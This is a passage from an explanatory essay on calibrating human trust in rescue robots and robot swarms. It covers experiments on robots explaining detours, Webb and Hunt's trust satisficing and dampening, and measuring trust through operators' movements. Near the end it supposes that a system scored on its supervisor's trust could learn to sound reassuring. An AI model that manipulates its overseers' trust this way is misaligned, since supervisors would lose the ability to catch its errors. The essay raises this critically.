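The researchers also varied how the mission ended. Some people were told that the riverbed was dry and the team arrived early, and others that it contained quicksand and the mission failed. Afterwards, people rated the robot 1.6 points higher on average when the mission had succeeded. The explanation did not significantly reduce the effect of failure, but people still rated the robot that explained itself 0.8 points higher on average than the silent one.

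The result is less reassuring than it first appears, because the explanation given in the failed missions was wrong. The riverbed had not fully dried, but people could not yet see the river when the robot gave its reason, so they could not check it. An explanation can therefore protect trust before anyone knows whether it is true. Giving a reason may still help, because it gives an operator something to verify.

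The experiment measured trust with a questionnaire but did not measure reliance. Participants had to stay close to the robot, so they could not choose the bridge instead. The experiment therefore does not show whether an explanation would stop people from overriding a good detour or persuade them to follow a bad one.

The experiment also involved only one robot, and its findings have not been tested on groups. If 30 robots changed course together, something would have to combine their explanations, and even accurate explanations might not show why the group changed course.

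### Repairing trust or keeping it sufficient

Much research on trust in robots is about how to repair trust after a mistake, for example with an apology, an explanation or a promise. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, argue that repair is only part of the problem, because trust can change gradually without any obvious mistake, and the amount of trust a task requires can change too. They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the current task.

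Correcting people's trust can mean raising it, or lowering it when a task is becoming too difficult for the robots. Webb and Hunt call lowering it "trust dampening", and one way to do this is to warn people about the robots' limits in good time. A third option is to give a person more control, so that the task requires less trust.

Some invented numbers can illustrate the third option. Suppose supervising a robot through a task takes 1 unit of staff time and prevents every error. If harm is measured in the same units, leaving the robot alone is worthwhile when its chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, is less than 1. In an empty building, where an error does 10 units of harm, the robot can work alone if it fails less than 10% of the time. Near civilians, where an error does 100 units of harm, it has to fail less than 1% of the time. The operator should therefore let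 a robot that fails 3% of the time work alone in the empty building but supervise it near civilians, and can do so without changing their opinion of the robot.

Repairing trust is still useful when people have come to trust a robot less than it deserves. If a technician has found and fixed a fault, an operator who keeps avoiding the robot wastes a working machine. Evidence about how to repair trust is mixed. Webb and Hunt cite research suggesting that apologies work better soon after the mistake and that explanations work less well after a serious one, with no method proving best overall. An apology also doesn't make the robot more reliable, so if it restores trust before anyone has fixed the fault, people may be worse off than if they had stayed suspicious.

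Aiming for trust that is "good enough for the task" has a similar danger. A mission might need more trust than the robots' reliability justifies, for instance because there are too few people to supervise them. Raising trust to that level would then be a mistake. Webb and Hunt's other two options avoid this problem, so it is sensible to establish how reliable the robots are in the present conditions, then decide how much they may do alone, and only then try to adjust the operator's trust to match.

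Adjusting trust during a mission also requires measuring it. Webb and Hunt rule out questionnaires in dangerous work because people would not welcome them in the middle of a rescue. They describe an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two mobile robots in a room of about 200 square metres. The researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots at one point, and one participant said afterwards that once trust is broken, there is none.

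Changes in people's trust, measured by questionnaire, correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt suggest that robots could track this match as an early warning that trust is falling. But a person may also move differently because they are tired, busy or looking for something. The correlation concerned one of two robots, and it is unclear what it would mean for a person to match the movements of a swarm of 50.

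Reliance is easier to observe but can also be misleading. An operator who rarely overrides the robots may trust them, or may be too busy to notice their mistakes. Delegation is a clearer measure. Webb and Hunt plan to use it in future experiments by having people choose whether to do part of a task themselves or give it to a robot.

Williams and colleagues also want the robots to estimate their supervisor's trust and guide it towards an appropriate level. Someone would first have to decide what level is appropriate, because their equation predicts how much a person trusts the robots, not how much they should. A system that scored itself on its supervisor's trust could learn to sound reassuring. That would be less likely if it were scored on how many of its wrong recommendations the supervisor catches and how many good ones the supervisor accepts.

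Handing control back to people is also harder with a group. An operator can take over when one robot in 50 meets a situation it should not handle alone. But if smoke fills a building and all 50 ask for help at once, they will have to wait in a queue, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. The plan for reducing the robots' autonomy therefore has to include what they do while they wait.
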